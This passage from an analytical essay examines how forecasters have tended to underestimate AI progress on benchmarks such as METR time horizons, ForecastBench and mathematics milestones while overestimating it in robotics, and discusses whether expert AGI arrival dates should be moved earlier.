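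The experts' figure of 3.4 hours is almost exactly what METR's older trend would give, whether or not they used it. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December. If it doubles about every four months, the faster rate METR had measured since 2023, it reaches 6.4 hours. By November, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably with a 50% success rate. Even if the 80% horizon is only a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, it would be four hours, and extending METR's latest trend from May gives about ten hours. The medians were therefore too low, though it is still unclear by how much.

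Forecasters have even been too cautious about AI's progress at forecasting. The ForecastBench test compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives LEAP's median dates for AI to beat them: 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a tie, which falls short of beating them. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had extended a straight line through earlier scores to parity in late 2026, so the trend was more accurate here than people's forecasts.

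In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the tie. It says AI hasn't equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. Its objection to the comparison is reasonable, because the superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024 and the institute had to estimate how they would do now.

### Do the errors run one way?

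On tests of mathematics, language and coding, most forecasting errors since 2022 have been underestimates of how fast AI would progress. Progress came sooner than the median forecast in XPT, in the 2022 milestones and in the LEAP questions that can be checked so far. The AI Digest respondents are a partial exception, perhaps because they already expected very fast progress.

An earlier tournament shows the same pattern, but only for benchmarks. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from the tournament, which Open Philanthropy funded. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the overall result showed little bias.

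The forecasts only partly support the idea that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effect on the world. The forecasts of public concern fit this idea, but the revenue forecasts contradict it, and the computing-power errors are weak evidence for it. Prieto points out that some of these errors came from a temporary jump in the price of graphics chips, caused by the pandemic and cryptocurrency mining. Others concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI.

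The forecasts that were most clearly too early involved robots or video games. Part of the reason may be lack of interest. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post suspected that a top lab could master Angry Birds quite easily and that none had tried. But lack of interest doesn't explain the delay with laundry, since a robot that could fold it as fast as a shop worker would be worth a lot of money.

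The choice of questions also favors underestimates of AI progress. Organizers prefer new, hard benchmarks because questions about old, nearly solved ones are dull. On a test where AI scores 2%, there is far more room for it to do better than expected than to do worse. AI companies also work on whatever the popular benchmarks measure. Forecasts about randomly chosen kinds of work might have been less one-sided.

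### From milestones to an arrival date

The 2016 forecast put HLMI 45 years away. We could correct it using the errors on the milestones, but the result depends almost entirely on which task we pick. The Putnam task was forecast to take 34 years and became feasible within about ten. If HLMI comes early by the same factor, it arrives around 2029. The laundry task was forecast to take 5.6 years and still wasn't feasible after seven. If HLMI is late by that factor, it arrives in 2072 at the earliest.

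There is a reason to give slow tasks more weight. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date is that of the last one:

arrival of HLMI = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ),

where *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the dates at which AI masters each task. If robotics comes last, a breakthrough in mathematics doesn't change the maximum at all, unless the mathematics or coding helps to speed up the robotics. People who expect AI to automate its own research think it will. For definitions of AGI that leave out physical work, like LEAP's, laundry drops out of the list and early success in mathematics counts for more.

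In the AI Digest survey, people with early and late HLMI dates forecast the milestones about equally well, so their accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group's dates. Epoch AI explains that even a clear difference might not have told us much, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect HLMI to take decades if they think benchmarks measure only a small part of what is needed. Ege Erdil holds roughly this view. Eli Lifland expects similar benchmark progress but gives a much earlier date, so we couldn't tell from benchmark scores which of them is right.

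### Should the dates move earlier?

The case for moving the expert dates earlier has three parts. Several groups, using different methods, underestimated AI's progress at mental tasks, in mathematics by a decade or more. In XPT, the superforecasters were the furthest off about AI, and they also expected advanced AI later than the specialists did. Finally, the tasks on which AI has beaten expectations, coding and mathematics, are close to AI researchers' daily work, so they bear on how quickly AI could help build its successors.

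Alexander argued in 2023 against making any such correction, because forecasters already worry about their own biases and each side sees bias only in the other. On this view, moving the group's date replaces "hundreds of smart people's guesses" about those errors with one quick guess. This is a good argument against moving a date because of a vague feeling that experts are too timid, but a weaker one against correcting a bias that has shown up in scored forecasts. Alexander was writing before the olympiad result and the Millennium proofs.

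A better objection is that forecasters learn. Prieto was about 80% sure that Metaculus users had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but expected them to have adjusted already. By 2026 LEAP's superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than its experts, and moving the superforecasters' date even earlier might correct the same mistake twice. Forecasters can also overcorrect, as the FrontierMath forecasts made after o3 show. But LEAP's time-horizon forecasts were still too low in spring 2026, so forecasters haven't fully adjusted.

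How much to adjust a forecast should therefore depend on when people made it and what it covers. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 is the easiest to fault, because its respondents didn't know how fast AI would improve at mathematics and coding, though the date also covers physical work, on which earlier forecasts were too optimistic. The scored forecasts suggest that LEAP's AGI date of 2050, which covers only non-physical tasks, is too late. They don't show by how much, since the panel gave that date before the Millennium proofs and nobody has published its revised one.
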